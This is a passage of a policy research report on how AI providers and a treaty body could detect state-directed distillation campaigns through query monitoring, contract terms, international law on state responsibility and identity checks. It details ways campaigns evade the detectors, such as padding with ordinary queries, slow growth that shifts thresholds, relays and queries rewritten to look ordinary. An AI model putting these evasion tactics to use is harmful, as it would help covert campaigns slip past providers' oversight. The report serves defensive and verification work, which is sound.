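The monitor summarises the topics of each account's queries and subtracts what was normal over the previous four weeks. The difference shows which topics the account favours more than usual, and how strongly. A maths campaign shifts all 50 of its accounts towards maths. The monitor finds the group of accounts whose shifts agree most, scores the group, and raises an alarm if the score is higher than in 99 per cent of past weeks.

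The best version, called hollowed selection, ignores the length of the arrows when it picks the group. It compares accounts a and b by

(yₐ · y_b) / (|yₐ| |y_b|),

where yₐ and y_b are their arrows. The result is 1 when both point the same way, whatever their lengths, and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose a campaign account has an arrow 10 units long, and the operator halves it to 5 by mixing in ordinary questions, which Khilar calls padding. A student who asks only about chemistry might have an arrow of 12, and a detector that gave weight to length would pick the student. Padding leaves the direction much the same, so 50 short arrows pointing towards maths can still stand out as a group.

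Setting the alarm threshold was as hard as designing the detector. Thresholds that Khilar set using early weeks gave false alarms in 12 per cent of later weeks instead of the intended 1 per cent, because the topics people ask about keep changing. The final design therefore compares each new week with whole past weeks. The test by Liu and colleagues wrongly flagged 0.3 per cent of normal windows in their own experiments but gave false alarms in 11.6 per cent of WildChat weeks. Much of the difference is probably because they drew their reference queries and normal test queries from the same pool, so normal traffic did not change between calibration and use.

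### Why ordinary customers set the limit

A monitor that looks for coordinated accounts will find some every week, even when there is no campaign. Khilar's central idea is that a monitor can detect a campaign only if it looks more coordinated than the most coordinated group of ordinary users that week. If that group scores above 3 in 1 per cent of weeks, a provider that wants false alarms in only 1 per cent of weeks must set its threshold at 3. A campaign that scores 2.9 will go unnoticed, even if it is collecting very valuable answers.

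In the extreme case, some group of ordinary users behaves exactly as the campaign does. Let π be the share of weeks in which such a group appears, and α the highest false-alarm rate the provider will accept. The detection rate then cannot exceed

α / π.

The monitor has to treat the campaign and the ordinary group alike. If it caught the campaign 60 per cent of the time, it would also raise an alarm in 60 per cent of the weeks when the ordinary group appeared. If such a group appeared in half of all weeks, at least 30 per cent of all weeks would have false alarms. To keep that figure to 1 per cent, the provider could detect the campaign at most 0.01 / 0.5, or 2 per cent, of the time. If the group appeared in only one week out of 50, the limit would be 50 per cent. A better algorithm for analysing the same queries cannot raise these limits. The provider would need different evidence, such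 as payment records.

Most campaigns will resemble ordinary use without matching it exactly, and the provider can then accumulate evidence over time. Let D measure how much the monitor's weekly scores differ with and without the campaign. The best possible test needs on average about

ln(1/α) / D

weeks to detect it. With α at 1 per cent, ln(1/α) is 4.6. If D is 1.5, detection takes about three weeks, and if D is 0.1, it takes 46. The formula assumes that the campaign continues throughout, that the weeks are independent and that the provider knows what both kinds of week look like. Real detection would probably take longer. For a state that needs its data within six months, a delay of 46 weeks is as good as never being caught.

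Khilar also calculated that the hardest campaign to detect would reuse real users' questions, but with a larger share of useful ones. In WildChat, about 1.5 per cent of ordinary queries resembled the maths problems. If a provider already knew which accounts to watch, a campaign of 19,680 queries over 12 weeks could add only about 51 maths questions to the 291 expected among that many ordinary queries while remaining hard to detect. The number of extra questions grows with the square root of the campaign's size, so four times as many queries allow only twice as many extra questions.

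That limit is strict only because the provider knows which accounts to check. When the monitor had to find the accounts itself, it almost always missed a campaign in which half the queries concerned maths, more than 30 times the normal share.

### What the monitor caught

The table shows the results for hollowed selection and how many percentage points a small student model gained on a school mathematics test from 3,000 of each campaign's queries. The last campaign ran only on the earlier weeks that Khilar used for development.

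| Campaign | Weeks in which hollowed selection caught it (per cent) | Student's gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems from a dataset | 100 | 10.4 |
| The same, with half the queries replaced by ordinary ones | 50 to 96 | 7.6 |
| Real users' maths questions, mixed with their other questions | 4 at most | 2.2 |
| Maths problems rewritten in the style of real users | About 0 | 4.4 |

Khilar's three main detectors caught the plain maths campaign in 86 to 100 per cent of the untouched weeks, with false alarms in roughly 2 per cent. On the development weeks, detectors that examined one account at a time caught almost none of these campaigns.

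Padding defeated two of the three detectors completely. The third, hollowed selection, still caught the padded campaign in 50 to 57 per cent of weeks in the main test. The figure was 89 per cent with a different embedding model, and 96 per cent when the monitor examined every reasonably active account in the week instead of a smaller sample. Because the rates varied this much over the same 17 weeks, a provider probably could not assume that any of them would apply to its own traffic.

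Detection also depended on the campaign's subject. On the development weeks, an earlier detector caught maths campaigns in 93 per cent of weeks and coding campaigns in 62 per cent, but a campaign using a broad mix of instructions in only 1 per cent. This is a problem for treaty monitoring, because a state that wants to raise its models' general ability would ask about many subjects, and a test for unusual topics is weakest against that kind of campaign. A provider would have to rely more on volume, shared templates and account records.

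An alarm usually identifies only part of a campaign. When the earlier detector raised an alarm, 94 to 100 per cent of the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign, but it flagged only 12 to 31 per cent of the campaign's accounts. The detector also reacts to any coordinated change of topic, so companies running a maths benchmark from several accounts triggered it about as often as distillers did.

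### Campaigns in a realistic crowd

The most serious weakness of these results is that the campaign's accounts made up 14 to 50 per cent of all the accounts the monitor examined. At a large provider, the share would be much smaller. For example, the 3,500 accounts that Anthropic counted at the peak of Alibaba's alleged campaign would be 0.35 per cent of a million active accounts. When Khilar reduced the share to 2.5 per cent or less, no detector caught campaigns reliably while keeping false alarms low.

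To find out why, Khilar kept the campaign at 50 accounts and increased the number of other accounts from 250 to 10,000. The earlier detector's success rate fell from 100 per cent to zero. But when Khilar specified which 50 accounts to score, their score was above the threshold however many other accounts there were. The evidence was still in the logs, but the detector had stopped finding it because other coordinated groups ranked higher.

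Scoring up to 20 candidate groups instead of one solved part of this problem. That version found 93 to 100 per cent of plain campaigns in crowds of up to 10,000, but only with thresholds that Khilar set using the test data, which a provider cannot do. With the best thresholds a provider could have set, false alarms rose to 5 per cent, and the detector caught 53 to 100 per cent of plain campaigns and 3 to 10 per cent of padded ones. Dividing the crowd into small groups does not help, since each group may then contain a single campaign account that looks normal by itself. Every detector failed in all 352 tests of this kind.

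Monitoring did much better when the provider already knew some of a campaign's accounts. Given 30 per cent of them, identified for example through a shared payment card, Khilar's method found nearly all the rest by comparing topics, even among 10,000 accounts. This test also used favourable thresholds and assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size. Even so, it suggests that reading queries is more useful for extending an investigation than for starting one.

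How much ordinary users coordinate also varies. Khilar compared real weeks with weeks in which the queries had been shuffled between accounts, and found that coordination was 1.14 times the shuffled level in the development weeks and 2.22 times in the later ones. WildChat records people chatting, whereas much of an API's traffic comes from software. API customers may well coordinate more, which would make campaigns harder to detect, but only a provider could measure this.

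### Slow growth, relays and throttling

A campaign that grows slowly can become part of the traffic the monitor treats as normal. In one test, the campaign grew steadily during the eight weeks before the monitor had to detect it. Hollowed selection then caught it in 32 per cent of weeks instead of 98, and the other two detectors fell from 89 per cent to zero and from 80 to 2. A longer history offers little protection because the threshold is the score that 99 per cent of past weeks stayed below. High-scoring campaign weeks therefore start to determine the threshold once they make up more than 1 per cent of that history.

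Keeping a fixed, old reference sample helped somewhat. On the development weeks, it raised one detector's success rate against a slowly growing campaign from 12 to 44 per cent, but the false alarm rate rose to 5.2 per cent. Khilar considers slow growth the most serious threat to all the detectors. This tactic suits a state better than a company, because a state can more easily spend months building up its traffic.

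Relays are potentially worse for the provider. If a relay's accounts look just like those of ordinary users, matching groups are always present and π is 1. The detection rate then cannot exceed the false-alarm rate, so the provider does no better than if it picked weeks at random. Real relays may be easier to detect. One that mixes several people's conversations in a single account, or forwards only the most valuable requests, could leave a pattern. For example, DeepSeek's alleged focus on users of coding tools might have made its accounts unusually specialised. Khilar did not simulate relays and calls simulating them the most important remaining experiment.

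A provider can also experiment on suspicious accounts instead of only watching them. Khilar simulated a provider that slows down a group of accounts in randomly chosen weeks and checks whether other accounts take over the work. Over 12 weeks there are 4,094 possible schedules, excluding the two that treat every week the same. The provider can compare the result under the schedule it used with what the other schedules would have shown, and so calculate how likely such a pattern is to arise by chance without knowing what normal traffic looks like.

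When the slowed group contained about half of a campaign, this test caught every campaign that moved its work to other accounts. Campaigns that did not move their work lost 40 per cent of their output. However, an innocent team with backup accounts also set off the test in 82 to 98 per cent of runs. Khilar estimates that a provider would slow down 16 to 42 legitimate accounts for each campaign it detected. The test also takes three months, and a fast campaign could finish in that time.

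### The price of stealth

Escaping detection is only worthwhile if the answers are still useful for training. Padding with ordinary questions reduced the gain of Khilar's student model by 24 to 48 per cent, depending on the size of the campaign. The model learned no mathematics from those questions, so a padded campaign performed about as well as a plain one with half as many queries. A distiller can make up for this by sending twice as many queries. A state could afford to double even a $19 million campaign, although the extra traffic might attract attention.

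The campaigns that escaped every detector lost more of the student's gain. The one built from real users' questions gave the student about a fifth of the plain campaign's gain. The most successful gave it 42 per cent, using maths problems that a language model had rewritten to sound like real users' questions. Both campaigns ran short of questions that were useful for training and also looked ordinary. Only 395 of the 5,000 rewritten problems passed as the work of real users.

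The 42 per cent figure does not establish a general ceiling. It comes from one very small student model and one test of 400 problems, on which the covert campaigns gained only 4 to 18 correct answers. The rewriting model was also small, at 1.5 billion parameters. A state could use a far better rewriting model, which would probably produce more problems that pass as real and so reduce how much the state loses by staying covert. A relay has no shortage of realistic questions, because its users supply them.

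In Khilar's tests, a stronger student model that already had the skill gained as much from 100 queries with padding as without it. States whose models are already close to the leading foreign ones therefore lose the least by being stealthy, and they also need the fewest queries.

### How many alarms would be real

Even an accurate monitor will mostly flag innocent customers if campaigns are rare. Suppose a provider divides its customers into 10,000 groups of related accounts, five of which are campaigns. Its monitor catches 90 per cent of campaigns and wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent groups. On average, it will raise 4.5 correct alarms and about 100 false ones, so only about 4 per cent of its alarms will be correct. Investigators would have to examine roughly 23 groups for each campaign they found.

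Reducing false alarms would help much more than raising the detection rate to 100 per cent, which would catch only half a campaign more on average. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, there would be about 10 false alarms, and 31 per cent of all alarms would be real. For half of all alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.045 per cent.

A provider could also require a second kind of evidence. If a check of payment records had the same accuracy and made its mistakes independently, it would leave about four real campaigns and one false alarm. But the mistakes may not be independent. A legitimate company that runs one script from several accounts may also pay for them with one card, and both checks would then flag it.

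Legitimate groups of accounts with the same technical habits are a particular source of false alarms. In the study of request timing, Khilar found about one group of real accounts sharing rotation software per hour for every few thousand active accounts on the Chutes service. If such groups were innocent and outnumbered campaigns ten to one, only 9 per cent of the alarms from a timing-based search would come from campaigns.

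False alarms also accumulate over time. If a monitor has a 2 per cent chance of a false alarm each week and the weeks are independent, its chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.98⁵², or 65 per cent. If three providers ran such monitors independently, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be about 96 per cent. An innocent customer may set off the monitor several weeks in a row, so false alarms would probably cluster, and a year without one would be somewhat more likely than calculated here.

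A stricter method adds up evidence across weeks and keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm at 1 per cent. It takes about three weeks to flag even an obvious campaign. That delay seems reasonable for an alarm that might lead to a dispute between governments, but a provider deciding which accounts to review could use the faster test.

A provider would have difficulty proving that its false-alarm rate was low. Khilar notes that 24 weeks without a false alarm are compatible with a true weekly rate of about 12 per cent. By the same reasoning, showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent would take about 300 independent weeks without a false alarm, or nearly six years, and traffic would change a great deal in that time.

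### How much a distiller gains before the alarm

In Khilar's tests, the monitor typically caught a plain campaign in its first week. By then the campaign had sent 1,640 queries, enough to raise the student's score by 8.8 points, more than half its gain from 10,000 queries. Under the stricter method, which usually took three weeks, the student gained 12.7 points before the alarm.

Real campaigns can move much faster. Alibaba's alleged average of 1.6 million exchanges a day amounts to 11 million a week. At that rate, matching the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used for its own distilled models would take half a day. A weekly monitor could document such a campaign but could not prevent a substantial transfer of capability.

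The number of exchanges a provider served before ending a campaign measures how late the provider acted. If two providers each face ten campaigns and eventually stop all of them, both have a detection rate of 100 per cent. But if one acts after a million exchanges per campaign and the other after 100 million, the distillers gain far more from the slower one. A small count does not always mean that the provider acted early, because the campaign may have been small.

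Published exchange counts probably overstate how long a provider took to first notice something. Anthropic tries to attribute accounts before it bans them, so some of the 151 million exchanges in Alibaba's alleged campaign may have occurred while Anthropic was already investigating. Figures for individual accounts can instead understate the delay. If an operator keeps replacing banned accounts, a campaign could last three months even though each account lasts only two hours.

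### Estimating the campaigns nobody found

A detection rate is the number of campaigns caught divided by the number that took place. Providers publish only the number caught. In its September report, Anthropic attributed campaigns to seven developers. That count is consistent with Anthropic having caught 88 per cent of developers (7 of 8) if it missed one, or 10 per cent (7 of 70) if it missed 63.

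The campaigns that providers describe are also likely to be the easiest to detect. Anthropic said that the volume, structure and focus of the prompts in its February cases differed from normal use. Campaigns that a provider has caught would be expected to differ in this way, so these cases reveal little about any that blended in.

Two providers could estimate the total by comparing what they found, a method that ecologists use to count animals. If the first provider finds n₁ campaigns, the second finds n₂, and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is

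N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

Suppose provider A finds 10 campaigns, provider B finds 8, and 4 of these are the same. A has found half of the campaigns on B's list, so it has probably found about half of all campaigns, which puts the total at about 20. Together they found 14, which leaves an estimated 6 that neither found. The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. An overlap of 3 would give a total of about 27, and an overlap of 5 would give 16.

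The calculation works only if the providers find campaigns independently. Suppose A tells B about the six campaigns that B missed, and B confirms them all. B's list grows to 14 and the overlap to 10, so the estimate becomes 10 × 14 / 10, or 14. That equals the number of campaigns the two have found, which implies they missed none, although the six undiscovered campaigns are still running. This problem already exists, because Anthropic shares intelligence with industry partners and the authorities. Sharing helps providers stop campaigns, but afterwards they cannot use their lists to estimate how many they missed.

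Differences between campaigns distort the estimate even without any sharing. If both providers caught the same 10 careless campaigns and missed 90 careful ones, the estimate would be 10 instead of 100. Campaigns that use only one provider's model can make the estimate too high, because the other provider has no chance of finding them.

A treaty could deal with the sharing problem by having each provider deposit a dated list of its own findings with a neutral body before it exchanges intelligence. The body could also run test campaigns with the providers' consent and, knowing how many it had run, calculate a detection rate directly. If a monitor caught all 30 campaigns in such a test, its true miss rate for similar campaigns could still be almost 10 per cent. The results would also apply only to the kinds of campaign the testers had thought of.

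### Careless, careful and relay-based campaigns

Detection rates depend so heavily on the type of campaign that a single figure would not be meaningful. The estimates here are judgements based on Khilar's experiments and the providers' disclosures, and nobody has measured the rates directly.

Careless campaigns reuse a prompt template, share payment details or send far more queries than ordinary customers. An attentive provider with good records could plausibly catch 80 to 95 per cent of them, usually within weeks, though they may still collect millions of exchanges before the provider stops them. In Khilar's tests, plain campaigns could be detected from their topics alone, but among unrealistically few other users. A real provider would also have templates, query volumes and account records.

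The range is much wider for careful campaigns, perhaps 10 to 50 per cent. These campaigns keep their accounts separate, grow slowly and mix useful questions with ordinary work. Reading the queries would probably catch very few of them at a large provider, since no detector worked at realistic account shares. Most detections would have to begin with a shared record or an operator's mistake. Request timing can reveal some more, but in Khilar's analysis an operator who disguised both the text and the timing escaped both tests. The lower end is more likely for a state that can use real companies and wait for years.

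No sound basis exists for estimating a detection rate for relays. If a relay closely reproduces ordinary traffic, analysing the queries will do no better than chance. Anthropic did find the relays it attributes to Moonshot and DeepSeek, so relays can leave other evidence, such as request metadata. Both companies were running large commercial services and may have made little effort to hide the relays. A treaty body should assume that query analysis would miss a well-run relay, and look for evidence from account records, the relay's users and people who work for its operator.

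## Telling state-directed distillation from ordinary customer use

Accusing a state of distilling a foreign model means claiming that someone trained a model on the foreign model's answers, that a rule forbade it, and that the state is responsible. Each claim needs different evidence. Queries can suggest that a customer is collecting training data. Contracts and treaty text determine whether the customer may use the answers that way. To connect the customer to a government, investigators usually need evidence from outside the provider's logs, such as orders, payments or company ownership.

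Accusers often treat these claims as one. Anthropic defines illicit distillation as a covert, industrial-scale campaign to reproduce a model's capabilities without authorisation, and SCSP calls authorisation the key distinction. That distinction suits a company protecting its product, but a treaty that caps training has a different purpose. If an American provider sold a foreign state's laboratory a licence to train on its model's answers, the laboratory would gain just as much capability as it would without permission. A student who breaks the same provider's terms to train a small poetry model doesn't change any state's position.

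Queries sometimes reveal a connection to a state. In its investigation of biological research, Anthropic learned from what one user shared with Claude that the work belonged to a state-supported programme. Another user wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude while working under a national research programme. Relays make this evidence less reliable. The surveillance footage in Moonshot's alleged relay probably came from a military user, but Anthropic attributes the relay to Moonshot. An investigator who judged those accounts only by their content might have blamed the military for a private company's campaign.

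### Customers who look like distillers

Suppose a software firm automatically sends a model requests for two million customer-support dialogues, using one template and varying the product and the complaint. That is about 13 times as many exchanges as Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February 2026. The firm might want the dialogues to test its software, train its human staff or train a chatbot, and the queries could be identical in all three cases. The subject does not distinguish ordinary use from distillation either, because the NSA, CISA and FBI list customer-service dialogue among the skills that Alibaba allegedly distilled.

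Benchmark runs are the best-measured example of innocent use that resembles distillation. Khilar simulated legitimate teams that sent the questions from GSM8K, a public test of school mathematics, through three or ten accounts. In the weeks used for development, these runs set off the earlier detector 79 to 80 per cent of the time, about as often as distillation did. The table shows each detector's alarm rate in the 17 later weeks, in per cent.

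| Detector | Distillation, 50 accounts | Benchmark, 10 accounts | Benchmark, 3 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khilar's earlier detector | 86 | 87 | 88 |
| Hollowed selection | 100 | 100 | 34 |
| Version that scores up to 20 groups | 97 | 97 | 93 |
| Query counts by topic | 61 | 46 | 46 |

The earlier detector responds to a shared change of topic, whatever the accounts do with the answers. Khilar had expected it to recognise machine-generated datasets, in which near-duplicates are rare, but the experiments ruled this out. The detector caught 94 per cent of campaigns of human-written maths questions and 79 per cent of campaigns of generated ones. A classifier meant to separate dataset text from ordinary chat caught nothing at the same false-alarm limit.

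An alarm from such a detector barely changes the odds that a group is distilling. In general,

odds after the alarm = odds before × (alarm rate for distillers / alarm rate for innocent groups).

If there are ten benchmark teams for every distiller, the odds before the alarm that a group is a distiller rather than a benchmark team are 1 to 10. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 0.86 / 0.87 barely changes them. The alarm helps separate both groups from the general public, but a provider needs other evidence to tell distillers from benchmark teams.

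Some of that evidence is easy to get, because a public benchmark has a fixed list of questions (about 1,300 in the test part of GSM8K), and a provider can check whether a group sends that list and then stops. This check works less well for private benchmarks, which companies keep secret so that models cannot train on the answers. It also can't rule out later training. A team that keeps a strong model's answers to the benchmark questions could decide to train on them a year after closing its accounts, without sending the provider any new queries.

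A company that uses a model as a grader can also be hard to distinguish from a distiller. Its queries contain another model's answers, a list of criteria and a request for a score, as do a distiller's when the teacher grades the student. The pattern of queries over time might help separate the two. A company checking its live chatbot would usually send one answer per customer question, whereas reinforcement learning produces many attempts at the same task, and the attempts should improve as training proceeds. But companies also compare several versions of a product before releasing it, so repeated attempts are only moderate evidence of training.

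Small academic and language projects can look suspicious even when they take care to avoid distillation. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a Tamil language model built with help from Claude, GPT and Gemini, which planned the work, wrote code and wrote the users' side of training conversations. Open-weight models wrote the replies that the Tamil model learned to imitate. A provider would see a customer building a language model and requesting invented conversations in bulk, but would not see that the replies came from elsewhere. A university with a similar project would look much the same, as would a state laboratory at first.

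### What providers' terms allow

Whether a customer may train on a model's answers depends on the provider. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids using outputs to train any AI model without prior authorisation. Its help page, *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?*, is more permissive. It lets customers train tools that don't compete with Anthropic's models, such as classifiers and summarisers, but also lists using outputs as training targets among the prohibited uses. The page therefore seems to both allow and forbid training a summariser on Claude's summaries.

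Anthropic's contracts are worded more narrowly than the policy. The commercial terms prohibit training "competing AI models" without express approval, according to ConductAtlas, a site that catalogues companies' terms. Anthropic's terms for schools include the same clause.

OpenAI's business agreement dated May 2025 forbids customers to use its models' outputs to develop competing models. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) contain a similar ban and also forbid attempts to extract or replicate the underlying models. xAI's consumer *Terms of Service* (April 2026) forbid distilling the service and using its outputs to build competitors. By contrast, DeepSeek (2025) expressly lets API customers train other models and gives distillation as an example. Databricks, which offers Moonshot's Kimi models on its platform, does not let customers use them to build or distil competitors.

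| Terms | Position on training with outputs | Stated exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, usage policy | Forbids training any AI model | Prior authorisation |
| Anthropic, help page | Forbids competing models, general chatbots and use as training targets | Non-competing tools, such as classifiers |
| OpenAI, business agreement | Forbids competing models | Classifiers that the customer does not distribute; fine-tuning within OpenAI's services |
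| Google, Gemini API | Forbids competing models | None in the clause |
| xAI, consumer terms | Forbids distillation and competing models | None in the clause |
| DeepSeek, API terms | Allows training and distillation | Not applicable |
| Databricks, Kimi models | Forbids competing products and models | None in the clause |

These rules do not cleanly separate distillation from other uses. The benchmark team trains nothing, but it would breach OpenAI's agreement if it used ten accounts to get around a rate limit. DeepSeek would allow the support firm to train a chatbot on its two million dialogues, whereas Anthropic's help page rules out training models for open-ended text. Under OpenAI's and Google's terms, permission would depend on whether a support chatbot competes with their products.

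Grading is harder still. OpenAI lets a customer train a classifier on its outputs if the customer keeps it in-house. A model that learns to score answers is arguably a classifier, so a developer might build one with permission and then use its scores to train a rival chatbot. OpenAI could reply that the developer had still used its outputs to develop a competitor, and the text of the agreement allows both readings.

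Contracts also bind only the people who accept them. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) considers AI outputs unlikely to qualify for copyright, which requires a human author, and notes that a court has refused to enforce terms that users accept by clicking. *No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training* (2026), however, describes a case in which an American appeals court enforced a consumer-only licence against a man who copied telephone listings for commercial resale, although copyright did not protect the listings. A developer that buys transcripts from a reseller may never have accepted any terms, so the provider's contractual claim would be mainly against the reseller.

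*Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) found that every provider it examined except DeepSeek barred consumers from training on outputs. All of them trained their own models on consumers' inputs and outputs unless the consumer opted out, an arrangement the study calls unfair. This gives some support to the Chinese commerce ministry's complaint of a double standard. However, the terms for Kimi, a model from one of the accused Chinese companies, also restrict distillation.

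### Three possible treaty rules

A treaty could ban unauthorised distillation, require states to declare distillation, or count some of the teacher's computation towards the student's compute cap. No published draft specifies which, and the choice would greatly affect what a monitor has to find out.

Under a ban on unauthorised distillation, the monitor must show both that a developer trained on a model's answers and that it lacked permission. Providers already investigate both points for their own reasons. But if a provider's terms define permission, a private company can change a state's treaty obligations by changing those terms. OpenAI's agreement lets it impose most significant changes with thirty days' notice. States would probably want the treaty, or a body it creates, to define what counts as authorised, because otherwise a provider could sell permission to exceed the compute cap.

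A duty to declare would require each state to report any models its developers train on the outputs of foreign models, along with the teacher model's name and the approximate number of tokens. The monitor could then compare these declarations with providers' records. It would still have to show that training took place, but it would not need to decide whether the developer had permission or what its motives were, because hiding a campaign would itself breach the treaty.

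The threshold for declarations would be hard to set. At 1,000 tokens each, the support firm's dialogues come to 2 billion tokens. A limit of 1 billion would therefore require the firm to declare a routine business product, while the thousand-example recipes that improved strong base models would fall far below it. A treaty could exempt narrow products, but someone would then have to judge which products are narrow. States would also need laws requiring companies to report to them, including on transcripts bought from resellers.

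Counting the teacher's computation avoids the question of permission altogether. The total for a student might be

C = C_student + C_answers + f × C_teacher,

where C_student is the computation used to train the student, C_answers is what the teacher used to produce the answers, C_teacher is what the teacher's own training took, and f is the share that the treaty assigns to the student. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter per token. If the teacher uses 100 billion parameters for each token, the support firm's 2 billion tokens add 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges, at 5,000 tokens each, add about 1.5 × 10²³. That is less than a sixth of the 10²⁴ FLOP at which the draft by Scher and colleagues would ban a training run.

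Counting only the compute used to generate the answers would therefore leave even the largest alleged campaign within that draft's limits. It would also miss most of the benefit, which comes from the teacher's training. Adding a fraction f of the teacher's training compute to the student's total can count too much. If the teacher took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and f is 1, any student, including the support chatbot, exceeds the ban's threshold fifty times over. If f is 1 per cent, the chatbot and a state's strongest model each have 5 × 10²³ FLOP added to their totals. The treaty could raise f with the number of tokens, but the same number of tokens helps some students far more than others.

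Providers would also have to reveal how large their models are and how much computation they used to train them. The monitor would still need to separate training from other use, because a state could buy a trillion tokens for its civil servants' office work without training a model.

Here is how the three rules would treat six cases.

| Case | Ban on unauthorised distillation | Duty to declare | Counting the teacher's computation |
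|---|---|---|---|
| A firm generates two million support dialogues | Breach only if it trains on them without permission | Declaration if it trains on them and exceeds the threshold | Small addition for the answers; f decides the rest |
| A team runs a benchmark from ten accounts | No breach unless it later trains on the answers | Nothing to declare unless it later trains on them | Nothing to add unless it later trains on them |
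| A university trains a small model | Depends on the teacher's terms | Probably below the threshold | Could exceed the cap if f is high |
| A company uses a model as a grader | Depends on whether the scores train a model, and whether the rule covers scores | Same uncertainty about scores | Must include the text that the grader reads as well as its short replies |
| A private laboratory distils with its government's knowledge but no orders | The state is in breach only if the treaty makes it answer for the laboratory | The state must declare what its companies do | The laboratory's total counts if the cap covers private developers |
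| A state laboratory buys answers through a contractor | Breach by the state if it lacks permission | The state must declare its own training | The state's own total rises |

A duty to declare appears the most practical of these. A monitor would have to find undeclared training, which is difficult enough, but would not have to interpret commercial contracts or estimate how much of a teacher model's ability a student model has absorbed. The duty would not limit distillation by itself, so a treaty might also cap the number of tokens a declared project could use.

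### When a company's conduct becomes the state's

International law does not normally hold a state responsible for what private companies do. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the general rules and their exceptions in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. A state is always responsible for its own organs, such as ministries and armed forces. Under Article 8, it is also responsible for people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Under Article 11, private conduct becomes the state's if the state "acknowledges and adopts" it as its own.

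International courts have disagreed about how much control Article 8 should require. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled on American support for the contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua. The United States had financed, trained and equipped them, but the court did not hold it responsible for their abuses because nobody had shown that it had effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place. In 1999 the appeals chamber of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a looser test in the case of Duško Tadić. It held that overall control of an organised armed group was enough, and that a state had this if it helped to plan the group's military activities as well as paying for them, even if it did not order each act. The International Court of Justice returned to effective control in its 2007 ruling on the genocide at Srebrenica.

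Suppose a ministry gives a private laboratory money and chips and tells it to match an American model by spring. The effective control test requires evidence that the ministry directed the collection of the model's answers, which an order to match the model does not necessarily provide. The ministry's funding and its part in planning the laboratory's work might together satisfy the overall control test. But the tribunal developed that test for armed groups with a chain of command, and a court might well refuse to extend it to a software company. A treaty's drafters should assume that the stricter effective control test would apply unless they write a different one.

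The case of a state laboratory that buys through a contractor is legally much simpler. If the laboratory is an organ of the state, its own training is the state's conduct, and a contractor that buys answers on its instructions acts for the state under Article 8. Using a contractor makes the connection harder to find but doesn't change who is responsible. A state-owned company falls between these cases because ownership alone does not make its conduct the state's. An accuser would need to show that the state used its position to direct the campaign.

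Some treaties remove most of this difficulty by making states responsible for private actors. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes each state internationally responsible for its national activities in space, whether a government agency or a private company carries them out. It also requires the state to authorise and continually supervise private activities. An AI treaty with a similar rule would make a state responsible for distillation by its companies, even without proof that the state ordered it.

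This would be a heavier duty for AI than for space. Few companies launch rockets, and everyone can see a launch, whereas thousands of companies train models on their own premises. The treaty would also have to define which state is responsible for a distillation campaign. Assigning responsibility by account location could burden the wrong governments, such as those of Singapore and Japan in the case of Moonshot's alleged relay. It would make more sense to hold responsible the state where the student model is trained or where its developer is based.

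The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a milder model. Its members must pass criminal laws that forbid people on their territory to do anything the convention forbids the state to do. A state that passes and enforces these laws in good faith does not automatically breach the convention when someone breaks them. States might accept this model more readily for distillation, but disputes would then be about whether a government had tried hard enough.

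### What the claim of government awareness would establish

American agencies allege that six companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which fits the case of a private laboratory whose government knows but gives no orders. Even if the allegation is true, it would not make the campaigns China's own conduct under Article 8, because knowing about a campaign is different from ordering or controlling it. The allegation also doesn't specify what officials knew. Chinese researchers have described distillation in published papers, so officials could easily have known about the practice without knowing about the fake accounts or any particular campaign.

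Article 11 would not help the accusers much either. The International Court of Justice found in 1980 that Iran became responsible for the occupation of the American embassy in Tehran once its leaders endorsed it and decided to continue it. Beijing has defended distillation as a neutral technique and called the accusations groundless, which is nearly the opposite of adopting the campaigns. Using a company's product also would not usually mean adopting the way the company made it. SCSP documents state use of DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models, and finds only indirect ties for MiniMax and Moonshot. These links show that the state benefits from the models, but not that it directed how the companies trained them.

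A state's awareness of distillation would matter much more if a treaty required states to prevent it. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for damage to British warships in the Corfu Channel, because Albania must have known about the mines there and gave no warning. The court relied on every state's duty not to knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states, so it did not need to decide whether Albania had laid the mines. A breach of a company's terms of service probably does not violate another state's rights, so this duty gives little basis for a claim about distillation today.

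A treaty could create the missing obligation. If it imposed a duty to prevent, a complaint like the one American officials made in Chengdu would put a government on notice. The complaint would not be proof, but the government would have to investigate and could not simply say that it had given no orders. A rule like Article VI would go further and hold the state responsible for the company's actions whether or not officials knew of them.

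## Identity checks on API and cloud customers

Query monitoring can show that a group of accounts behaves like a coordinated campaign, but it reveals little about who controls them. Banks face a similar problem, and know-your-customer rules require them to establish who a customer is and who owns it. For an AI provider, such rules would add the customer's verified legal identity, its owners, its location and its declared purpose to the query records.

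If a provider verifies the legal person behind each account, it can group all of a company's accounts even if they use different payment cards. Ownership records might show that a trading firm in Singapore belongs to a laboratory elsewhere. The customer's location matters if a treaty holds states responsible for developers on their territory. Investigators can also compare a customer's declared purpose with its queries. For example, a provider would have good reason to question a customer that signed up to build a travel chatbot and then asked the model to grade 50,000 mathematical proofs.

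Identity records would also help clear innocent customers. In the earlier example of 10,000 groups of accounts, a monitor raised about 100 false alarms and 4.5 correct ones. If registered identities explained 80 of the false alarms (for instance, ten accounts running a benchmark might all belong to one software company), the share of correct alarms would rise from 4 to 18 per cent. This assumes that the records would not also clear a real campaign, which they might if a state worked through genuine companies abroad.

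### Renting computers and querying models

Most existing proposals for identity checks cover customers who rent computing power, not those who query a model. Checks on cloud customers could help uncover the training of a student model on rented chips. But an API customer buys only answers and can train on them anywhere, so a state that collects answers abroad and trains on its own chips would never appear in a cloud company's customer records.

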